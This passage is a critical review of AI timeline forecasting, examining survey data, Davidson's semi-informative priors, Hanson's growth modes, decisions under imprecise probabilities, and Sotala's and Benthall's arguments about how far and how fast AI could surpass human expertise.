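Batin and colleagues also cite a large poll as showing that AI will master human language around 2026, and that machines have an even chance of exceeding people at every task by 2062. This poll is the 2016 AI Impacts survey, whose results Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The later date is off by one year, since the survey's combined forecast was 2061.

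The earlier date is a misreading. Nobody asked the researchers when AI would master language. They gave 2026 as the date when AI would write a high-school history essay good enough to get high grades and pass a plagiarism check, and only 42 people answered that question. Other questions about language produced very different dates:

| Task | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Translating about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
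| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 |
| Translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document | 2033 |
| Writing a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 |

"Mastering language" could mean any of these, or all of them, so the survey gives no reason to choose 2026 over 2049.

Batin and colleagues also omit how much the respondents disagreed. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put the even chance at 74 years. The person who was 40 in 2017 would be 69 on the first forecast and 113 on the second.

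### What doubles every year

Batin and colleagues write that achievements in AI double every year in areas such as text understanding, speech, vision and conversation. They cite *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), for which Eckersley and Nasser collected published test scores for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Eckersley and Nasser recorded each test on its own scale. They described their work at that stage as gathering data, which they hoped would eventually show where AI was heading.

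An "achievement" has no unit, so the claim can only be tested on particular scores. In Eckersley and Nasser's data, the winning error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, halving about every 23 months. The lowest error rate for reading handwritten digits took ten years to fall from 0.4% to 0.21%. On CIFAR-10, another image test, accuracy reached 96.5% in February 2015, and no result listed for the next two years beat it.

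Even the ImageNet figure depends on counting errors rather than correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 72% to 98% in seven years, an increase of about a third, and it cannot double from there because it cannot exceed 100%.

Conversation is even harder to measure. Eckersley and Nasser used scores from the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, but warned that the measure was unstable because the questions changed each year. They also listed a test of generality, which required a single system to solve every problem in the collection that at least one system had already solved. No system had passed it, so rapid progress on separate tests could happen with little progress towards a system that could do everything.

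### Near-human AI in the 2020s

Batin and colleagues also write that, if trends in neural networks continue, AI able to do most of what an ordinary person can do, apart from some complex creative work, could arrive as soon as the 2020s. Their source, Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, went further and argued that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. The citation therefore supports the claim, but only as well as Shakirov's own argument does. Apart from recent test scores, he relied on a comparison with the brain:

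1. About 70% of the human cortex handles vision, speech and learning from reward.
2. Neural networks already do these jobs about as well as people.
3. The rest of the cortex has much the same structure, so it probably works on the same principles.
4. Neural networks should therefore be able to do the remaining jobs within a few years.

The second step treats a high score on a test as if the test covered everything a brain region does. Shakirov's own figures also count against it. In noisy recordings, the best speech system got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for people. The third step resembles Bostrom's earlier argument from the uniformity of the cortex and, like his, doesn't show how long the work would take.

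Shakirov based his estimate on image recognition, where neural networks had gone from their first big contest win to human-level scores in under three years. He expected a similar gap between an early neural chatbot, published in 2015, and human-level reasoning. That implied human-level reasoning by 2018, but chatbots were still far from it that year.

Shakirov did better at predicting how progress would happen. He predicted that chatbots would write coherent stories and show common sense simply by getting better at predicting the next word. Language models later improved in much this way, but it took several years, and he had thought it might happen within one.

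Shakirov admitted that the arguments might favour his side only narrowly, by about 60 to 40. He also thanked Turchin as one of the writers who had inspired him, so the opinion Batin and colleagues cited was not completely independent.

### AI's growth and human ageing

An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every seven years. Without that increase, people could live for thousands of years. Batin and colleagues calculate an average of 5,925 years if everyone kept the risk of a ten-year-old American girl, which is 0.0084% a year. (Dividing one by that risk gives about 11,900.)

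They suggest that AI, which they take to double every year, could potentially compensate for the doubling risk of death. The comparison is persuasive because one year is so much shorter than seven. But AI test scores and the risk of death have no common unit, so the faster growth of one does not cancel the growth of the other. The argument needs a further premise about how much each improvement in AI lowers the risk:

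risk after t years = risk now × 2^(t/7) ÷ R(t)

Here R(t) is the factor by which AI-based medicine has reduced the risk. To cancel the effect of ageing, R must double every seven years. If AI doubles every year, each doubling has to cut the risk of death by about 9.4%. If each doubling cut it by only 2%, the risk would still double every 8.8 years.

Batin and colleagues don't estimate this number, but they warn that medicine takes up new AI slowly. They report that in 1979 a computer program could already make a diagnosis better than doctors, yet no large-scale AI revolution in healthcare came in the following decades. This is evidence that AI can do very well on a medical test without lowering death rates much.

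### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Batin and colleagues call the ability to self-improve an "obvious consequence" of human-level AI. They cite Bostrom for the claim that the era of human-level AI will be brief. Bostrom argues for this at length in his book, but they repeat only his conclusion, so their readers have to take it on his authority.

A machine that matches a human researcher can help improve AI, but thousands of human researchers have already worked on it for decades. Whether such machines would improve it much faster than people do depends on how many of them could run, how quickly they could work and how hard the remaining problems are.

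The surveys that Batin and colleagues cite only partly support a short interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The 75% chance reported by Müller and Bostrom was for a period of 30 years, over which a person's yearly risk of dying rises almost twentyfold.

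Later in the paper, Batin and colleagues write that trends and polls can predict narrow and human-level AI, but that superintelligence is "by definition unpredictable". This doesn't fit with their claim that superintelligence will follow soon after human-level AI, since a date for human-level AI would then also give an approximate date for superintelligence. Even if people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, they may still have evidence about when someone will build one.

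### Conclusions that do not need a date

Batin and colleagues acknowledge that AI forecasting is difficult. They mention AI winters, periods when funding and enthusiasm declined, and allow that growth may level off along an S-shaped curve. They therefore keep their description of the stages of AI "agnostic to timelines". They consider one scenario in which human-level AI arrives within two decades and another in which it arrives by the end of the century, but assign no probability to either. The second scenario includes the first, and neither covers an arrival after 2100 or no arrival at all.

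Batin and colleagues depart from this neutrality. They call it pessimistic to expect the era of narrow AI to last until 2075, although the North American respondents in the 2016 survey put the even-chance date at 2090. In their conclusion, they write that they have estimated when the most advanced AI will arrive, and they claim to have shown that AI's exponential growth makes people more likely to reach escape velocity. They haven't established the rate of growth or the link between AI and death rates that this second claim requires.

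Their case for research on ageing holds up much better. They guess that a drug that slows ageing might lengthen human life by around 5%, or four years. They also cite Bostrom's estimate that each day of delay in reaching a superintelligence able to reverse ageing costs 100,000 lives. Suppose such drugs were in use everywhere and postponed each of those deaths by four years. Whenever the cure arrived, about four years' worth of people who would have died before it would still be alive:

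100,000 deaths a day × 365 days × 4 years ≈ 146 million people

The argument works about as well for 2050 as for 2090, so its conclusion that the research could save millions of people does not depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. It still requires that superintelligence eventually arrives and cures ageing, and that the drugs come into wide use first. Batin and colleagues point out that if human-level AI came within a few years, it would make the drugs obsolete before anyone had finished developing them. Their suggestion that AI might save billions also requires either an early date or medicine that improves quickly enough to reach escape velocity.

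Turchin dealt with timing more directly in *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI* (*Futures*, 2019). He argued that people concerned with safety should look for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI rather than the median date for human-level AI. To estimate that earliest date, he combined polls with trends in neural networks and hardware. This makes the purpose of the forecast much clearer. The 2016 survey, for example, gave human-level AI a 10% chance within nine years, which matters a great deal for safety even though the date for a 50% chance was decades later.

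The earliest plausible date still depends on how small a probability counts as plausible, and a 1% threshold gives a much earlier date than a 10% one. The right threshold depends on what the forecast is for. Someone preparing for dangerous AI has most to lose if it comes early, but a late arrival is worse for someone hoping to live until superintelligence.

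## Base rates and starting probabilities

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer project. Once a year she learns how much effort AI researchers have put in and whether they have built human-level AI, but nothing about how their systems work. Davidson asks what probability she should give to human-level AI existing by a given year. Her answer is a prior, a probability that a forecaster assigns before looking at more detailed evidence such as test scores.

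The prior matters because people with different priors reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster finds evidence that is ten times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. That evidence raises a prior of 12% to 58%, but a prior of 3% only to 24%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

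The same reasoning works for failures. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (N + 2), as if we had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance that the next n trials all fail is:

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1)

Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one success:

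P = n ÷ (N + n + 1)

If each calendar year since 1956 is a trial, and nobody builds human-level AI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. The chance of success in the following ten years is then 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

We could count research effort instead of years. Suppose we divide effort into many small units, and the next decade brings as much effort as all the past. Laplace's rule then gives about a 50% chance of success in that decade. Effort could easily grow that fast. Davidson cites a count of peer-reviewed AI papers that grew by about 11% a year for two decades. If cumulative effort kept growing at that rate, it would reach 2.8 times its present level in ten years, and the rule would give 65%.

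The evidence about AI is the same in all three calculations. Davidson found a similar spread when he applied the rule to the period from 2020 to 2036. The rule gave a probability of 20% when he counted each calendar year as a trial, 71% when he counted each year of work by an individual researcher, and 14% when he counted each 1% increase in the total work done so far.

The size of the unit makes little difference after so many failures, since using months instead of years only raises the 12% to 12.5%. The choice between time and effort matters much more, and both options have implausible implications. Counting years implies that the small field of the 1960s had as good a chance each year as today's industry. Counting hours of work implies that an hour now achieves as much as an hour then, although researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first. Counting percentage increases in total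 work allows for this, because each increase takes more work than the last.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the post announcing Davidson's report, suggested counting the people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen member of the group should expect AI soon. This argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, and it's unclear why these people are the right group to sample from.

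Laplace's rule also doesn't account for how hard the goal is. Researchers have failed to build superintelligence for the same 70 years, so the rule gives superintelligence a 12% chance of arriving in the next decade too, although it is harder to build than human-level AI.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives even odds of success on the first one. Applied to AI in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have given much lower figures. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

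- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly failures lower that chance. If it starts at 1 in 100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition says what one attempt is.

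With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/F, the formula becomes:

P = n ÷ (F + N + n − 1)

Setting F to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Raising F to 300 lowers the chance for the ten years after 2026 from 12% to 2.6%.

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes. The last column of the table below shows the formula's result for each of his figures, with 70 failures and ten more years.

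| Reference class | First-trial probability, per year | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% or 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

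Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. Its 11 successful research efforts took a median of 75 years, but the class leaves out fields that failed. The third class rests on the assumption that only two comparable transformations have ever happened. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thought them the least informative because proving a theorem is so unlike building AI. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

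He then repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial. One was a 1% increase in the total years of research so far, and another was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Both were growing unusually fast, so they put more trials into the years before 2036 and gave higher probabilities:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
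| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(Some of the lower computation figures already give weight to a late start.)

Davidson's central estimate gave each kind of trial a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His cautious choices gave a 1% chance by 2036, and his aggressive choices gave 18%.

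Davidson also calculated that the 8% probability would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without human-level AI. That figure relies on growth forecasts from around 2020, which now look too low. His central estimate assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 22,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. By Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about three-quarters of that growth, counted in 1% steps, had happened by 2025. Each of those steps counts as a failed trial, which lowers the probability. But if growth continues, there will be far more trials before 2036 than Davidson allowed for, which raises it.

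### How much the failures show

Davidson's model gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that human-level AI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only to 1/370. Someone who now gives a much lower figure must have other reasons for thinking the problem extremely hard.

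The failures should lower confidence more among people who expected quick success. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that human-level AI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year. By 2020, 64 years without success should have raised her probability of impossibility to 67%. If she had instead put the first-year chance at 1 in 300, that probability would have risen only to 23%.

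One of the report's academic reviewers objected to how the model handles change over time. If human-level AI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the chance of success changes after each one. A government hostile to AI research, or a war to stop a rival from developing human-level AI first, would also change it. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed.

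Davidson tested models in which several steps must happen in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low and rises, and after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This holds only if both models give the same chance of success in the first hundred years and the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. People who follow AI do have some idea, and Davidson accepts that for some of them this is the most important evidence available.

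A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, made a more basic complaint, denying that AI research had a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability and calling the method useless. Davidson's model does not need literal trials, because it is equivalent to a probability distribution over how long the work will take. For instance, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within 299 years. A forecaster can ask whether that sounds right without believing that research is a series of yearly trials, though her answer still depends on judgement.

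### Hanson's growth modes

The reference class can also be the history of the whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods, which he called modes, each with its own steady growth rate:

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
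| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode follows with a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within a century, and mentioned computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. An economy could speed up without superintelligence, so his argument would need a further step to reach it.

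The argument rests on very few cases. The human economy has changed mode only twice, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson adds a third case by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, but brain size is not economic output. The early data are also sparse, with only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC.

The date is the weakest part of Hanson's forecast. Hunting doubled output about 8.9 times and farming 7.6 times. Industry had already doubled it more than 9.2 times when Hanson wrote, so by those precedents the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Only the comparison with brains gave a future date on this count, 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

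Hanson assumes that the lengths of the growth modes are independent draws from the same distribution. Even if that is true, two past cases can't rule out a long wait, because the chance that a third draw is larger than both others is one in three, whatever the distribution.

The predicted growth rate is also less certain than it looks. Hanson fitted a second model, a simple sum of four growth curves, that had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the first. Under this model, output in the next mode could double every 18 days or only every four years. His preferred model also predicted that the present economy would speed up until output doubled every 6.3 years. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

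In a December 2000 revision, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. This caution is fair, given only two or three cases. They give some reason not to dismiss a drastic acceleration as unprecedented, but they barely help in choosing between 2040 and 2100.

### The reference class problem

Suppose a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons wants to know her chance of living to 80. She belongs to two groups, smokers and marathon runners, and their survival rates differ. Philosophers call the question of which group's statistics to use the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, argued in a 2007 paper that the problem arises for people who define probability as frequency, and that versions of it arise for any other account of probability substantive enough to guide our expectations.

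AI belongs to many reference classes. It is an ambitious research goal, a technology that could transform work, and a subject on which experts have made failed promises. Even for Davidson's first class, the formula gives a probability of 2.6% to 7.8% for 2036, depending on how we interpret the class. A class of failed promises would give a lower figure.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A smoker who runs marathons could follow this advice if someone had studied marathon runners who smoke. The advice doesn't help with AI, because the classes overlap but none lies inside another, and a class narrow enough to combine them would contain few or no past cases.

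Hájek proposes treating probabilities as conditional from the start. A person's chance of living to 80 given that they smoke and their chance given that they run marathons can both be correct, and neither is the single true probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which one to use when making a decision.

Davidson replies that forecasters should use several reference classes and weight them by relevance. A forecaster who does this doesn't have to rely on one comparison, and she can adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose she starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 years without success was 61% under the first and 94% under the second, so by 2020 her weights should be 39% and 61%.

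Weighting several classes is better than silently picking one, because it lets other people see the forecaster's judgements and change them. But it doesn't make those judgements neutral. In the example, 64 years of evidence barely favoured one hypothesis over another that differed from it by a factor of ten, so the final weights still mostly reflect the starting weights. Davidson says he set his own weights by intuition.

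### One number or a range

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, but he thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%. Some philosophers think evidence this thin doesn't justify a single number. They think a forecaster should instead have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, and should count something as likely only if it is likely under every probability in the set.

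The reviewer who worried about change over time also preferred a set of probabilities to a single one, and gave the example of two coins. We know that one is fair and know nothing about the bias of the other. Giving each coin a probability of one half of landing heads doesn't show how much less we know about the second.

Defenders of single numbers can answer that the two coins differ in how we should respond to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, we should still give the fair coin an even chance of heads, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12 for a coin of unknown bias. Davidson's virtual successes similarly represent how firmly a forecaster holds her starting estimate. This answers the coin example, but it doesn't explain why the estimate should start at 1/300 rather than 1/200. The case for a range is strongest here, because nothing in Davidson's evidence favours either figure.

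MIRI set limits of this kind in a 2013 post, arguing that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. Many probability curves fit within those limits, but Davidson's central prior does not, because it gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2100 or never. The two are compatible if evidence about AI's actual progress, which Davidson deliberately left out, raises the probability of earlier arrival enough to meet MIRI's limits.

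A range of probabilities still needs endpoints, and exact endpoints of 1% and 18% are no easier to justify than a single estimate of 8%. The main objection to ranges is that they can leave a decision undetermined. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if human-level AI arrived by 2036. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that arrival is above 5%. An official who puts the probability at 8% should spend the money. An official whose range runs from 1% to 18% can't tell whether to spend it, because the spending is worthwhile at only some of the probabilities in her range.

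The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that someone who holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one can end up refusing a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet wins $15 if human-level AI exists by 2036 and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet has the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of the bets, but someone whose range runs from 30% to 70% may turn down the first and then the second, giving up the $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that she should consider the two bets together, but decisions about AI rarely come in pairs that offset each other this way.

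Another response is to add a rule for deciding when the probabilities disagree. The official could choose the option with the smaller possible regret. If the probability is 18%, refusing to spend gives up an expected $2.6 billion, while if it is 1%, spending wastes an expected $0.8 billion, so under this rule she should spend the money. The reviewer preferred a version that first multiplies each regret by a weight for how seriously she takes the probability behind it. If she takes 18% only a quarter as seriously as 1%, the $2.6 billion shrinks to $0.65 billion and she should keep the money. But she has to choose the weights first, and the evidence doesn't determine those either.

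Sarma and colleagues recommend making contingency plans and naming in advance the observations that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The official could pay for the planning now and hold back the rest of the money until one of those signs appears. This works as long as the preparations take less time than the interval between the sign and human-level AI, but she can't infer the length of that interval from her original range of probabilities.

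## Sotala's argument from human expertise

Base rates may help to date human-level AI, but they don't show how far AI could go beyond that level or how quickly. Sotala takes up those two questions in his 2017 paper, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. He offers no date of his own. His evidence comes mostly from psychology: if we know what makes some people much better than others at a task, we can ask whether machines could have more of it. The argument runs:

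1. Intelligence is the ability to learn, from few observations, to predict which actions will serve one's goals.
2. Human experts do this with mental representations, which tell them what matters in a situation and what to expect, and with simulations built from those representations.
3. AI expertise will work in a similar way, at least in part.
4. AI could improve on both the representations and the simulations.
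5. So AI could come to outperform people substantially, and might do so quickly.

### Expertise as prediction

The first premise adapts a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who compared 70 existing definitions of intelligence. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent receives an observation and a reward after each action, and its intelligence depends on how much reward it can collect across all the environments. Sotala treats this as a measure of learning, because an agent that needs fewer observations to discover which actions bring reward will collect more of it.

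He supports the second premise with Gary Klein's research on firefighters and other professionals. Novices compare their options one by one and often still choose badly. Experts usually recognize the type of situation and know at once what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, they simulate it mentally. A firefighter planning a rescue might imagine attaching a harness at different points and picture the force on the person's body. He knows from experience which points are worth considering.

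The third premise rests on a similarity between people and machines. Neither can check every possibility, so both have to learn which features of a situation predict what will happen. Programmers used to choose those features, but modern neural networks find many of them on their own.

At this level of description, almost anything that learns resembles a human expert, so the similarity doesn't show that machines can easily remove the limits people face. Working memory, the amount a person can keep in mind at once, is one such limit. Sotala warns that it differs from a computer's memory and may depend on how well someone separates relevant from irrelevant information, in which case adding memory chips wouldn't enlarge it.

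### How far ahead anyone can see

Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence, two critics of the idea that AI could rapidly become all-powerful, argue that the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. Sotala quotes Lawrence's version at length in an early draft. Small errors in a forecast grow as it looks further ahead, until they swamp it and more computing power no longer helps. If errors double every d days, the range of a useful forecast is:

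range = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but denies that people are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. The best volunteers became the first superforecasters, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects.

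The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2 × (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The last column below converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to give the actual outcome on every question to get that score.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
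|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, end of second year | 0.07 | 81% |
| Superforecasters, end of first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Other participants, end of first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Someone who always answers 50% | 0.50 | 50% |

Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. He concludes that better forecasts don't always require an exponential increase in effort.

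Part of the first-year gap comes from selection, since people became superforecasters by scoring well that year. The second-year score is better evidence, but by then superforecasters were working together in teams, and Sotala gives no score for the other participants that year. He also repeats a claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. As he points out, the claim comes from a newspaper columnist who heard it from an unnamed participant, and the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

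The contest shows that most people could forecast events in the coming year much better than they do, but it shows little about longer periods. In a footnote, Sotala cites Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of political forecasts gets close to chance three to five years ahead. If errors in such forecasts doubled every 100 days, forecasters would need initial errors about 250 times smaller to extend their range from 300 days to three years. Superforecasters may already have made most of the improvement that was possible.

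Sotala replies that how predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. He also cites software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. But the researchers checked those judgements against people's answers to a questionnaire, and matching those answers is much easier than predicting what someone will do next year.

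Sotala's better reply is that an AI may not need to see far ahead. A chess master can't calculate a win from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better to each new position. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but good forecasters can predict how governments will respond once such an attack has happened. A system that made better decisions every month could get far ahead over ten years without a ten-year plan. This advantage shrinks when early decisions are hard to reverse, as when a company spends years building a chip factory.

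### Would larger simulations be better?

According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps. He suspects that working memory sets the limit. Computer models can contain tens of thousands of variables, so Sotala expects AI with enough computing power to run much more detailed simulations than people can.

One of his examples is a superforecaster who had to predict whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production in 2014. The forecaster weighed the country's financial reserves, its need to fund social programmes, and the possibility that its rulers thought they couldn't control the price. He concluded that it "felt no-ish, 80%", and he was right. But he had no explicit model that he could inspect and correct afterwards. An AI could investigate each factor in a separate process and combine the results in such a model.

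There is some evidence that dividing up the work helps. In the first year of Tetlock's contest, teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with similar training, and in the second year they scored 0.02 to 0.08 better. Sotala thinks AI processes could gain more, because human teammates must each read much of the same material and can share what they learn only as fast as they can write.

The evidence that more factors produce better forecasts is weaker. Sotala describes an economist who predicted fairly accurately how Poland would change as it moved to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts named the first two and otherwise mostly followed their political leanings. The example suggests choosing the right factors matters a lot, but it doesn't show that 3,000 factors would work better than three. The economist's main mistake was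 to expect the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did. A model with thousands of economic variables would have produced the same error if it had left out the government's caution.

Sotala thinks improvement could nonetheless be quick. Larger simulations need better algorithms, and an AI might find those through mathematics and programming, without slow experiments in the outside world. He also cites Yudkowsky's point that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. But evolution took millions of years to produce humans from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, so this comparison is little evidence of how quickly an AI could improve.

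### From gifted people to machines

An AI also needs to learn what to put in its simulations. To argue that learning ability could go well beyond ours, Sotala cites differences among people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people selected between 1972 and 1997. Sotala compares the top and bottom quarters of participants from the most able 1% of the population, along with a group at the one-in-10,000 level.

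| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| One in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

Even within the top 1% by ability, the most able were about twice as likely as the least able to hold a patent and more than seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university. These figures suggest that extra ability still matters among people who are already very clever.

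Tenure exaggerates the effect, however, because universities offer a limited number of posts. When many strong candidates compete for one job, someone whose research is only slightly better can get it. Patents are a better measure, but gifted children may also have had wealthier parents or better teachers, which could help them earn patents too.

The study also covers a narrow range of ability. On a standard IQ scale, the top 1% starts at about 135 and the top one in 10,000 at about 156, so the study mostly compares people within about 20 points of one another, all with the same basic kind of brain. It does not measure how useful it would be to surpass the ablest people by as much as they surpass everyone else.

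Sotala gives a separate argument that intelligence could usefully exceed the human level. The size of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence. These limits are unrelated to the point at which more intelligence would stop being useful, so it would be a strange coincidence if that point lay exactly at the human level. This is a good reason to think machines could learn better than people, but it doesn't show how much better. He also allows that the benefits of added intelligence may have been diminishing all along while remaining large enough for evolution to keep increasing it.

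An AI could also be cleverer than any individual without being more powerful than humanity. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using aids such as technology. People have become far more capable over the last few thousand years with much the same brains. An AI that surpassed every individual scientist could still have to catch up with what thousands of scientists achieve using laboratories and specialized equipment. Sotala's paper sets aside the fact that by the time general AI exists, people will have sophisticated narrow AI that could help them detect it and respond.

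### Benthall's Bayesian argument

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that an AI would have to learn slowly because it can gain knowledge only by interacting with the world. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) makes a more formal objection based on Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion.

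To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He imagines a system that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, P(H) is its prior and D is the data. The system can improve its predictions in four ways, and each has an obstacle:

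- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without learning from data.
- It can get better data, but this requires contact with the outside world, and how hard that is depends on the world.

A system that only rewrites its own software will therefore run out of improvements. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion through algorithms alone is very unlikely, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware. He doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

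Sotala answers that an AI can learn much from existing data. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and learn from the difference. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. In the early draft, Sotala estimates that AlphaGo trained for about a year, while Lee had been a professional since 1995. For social skills, an AI could test its predictions against the many conversations people have recorded online.

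Records are less useful outside games. AlphaGo could play against itself because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does. A system that studies a million recorded negotiations learns how people responded to past offers, but it may be wrong about an offer nobody has made. Sotala recognizes that an AI can't simulate people as perfectly as a board game, and that physics would probably need new experiments. He suggests that an AI could start with fields such as mathematics and software security and might gain enough power from those alone. It might, but an AI that mastered the easiest fields quickly could still take a long time to become superintelligent.

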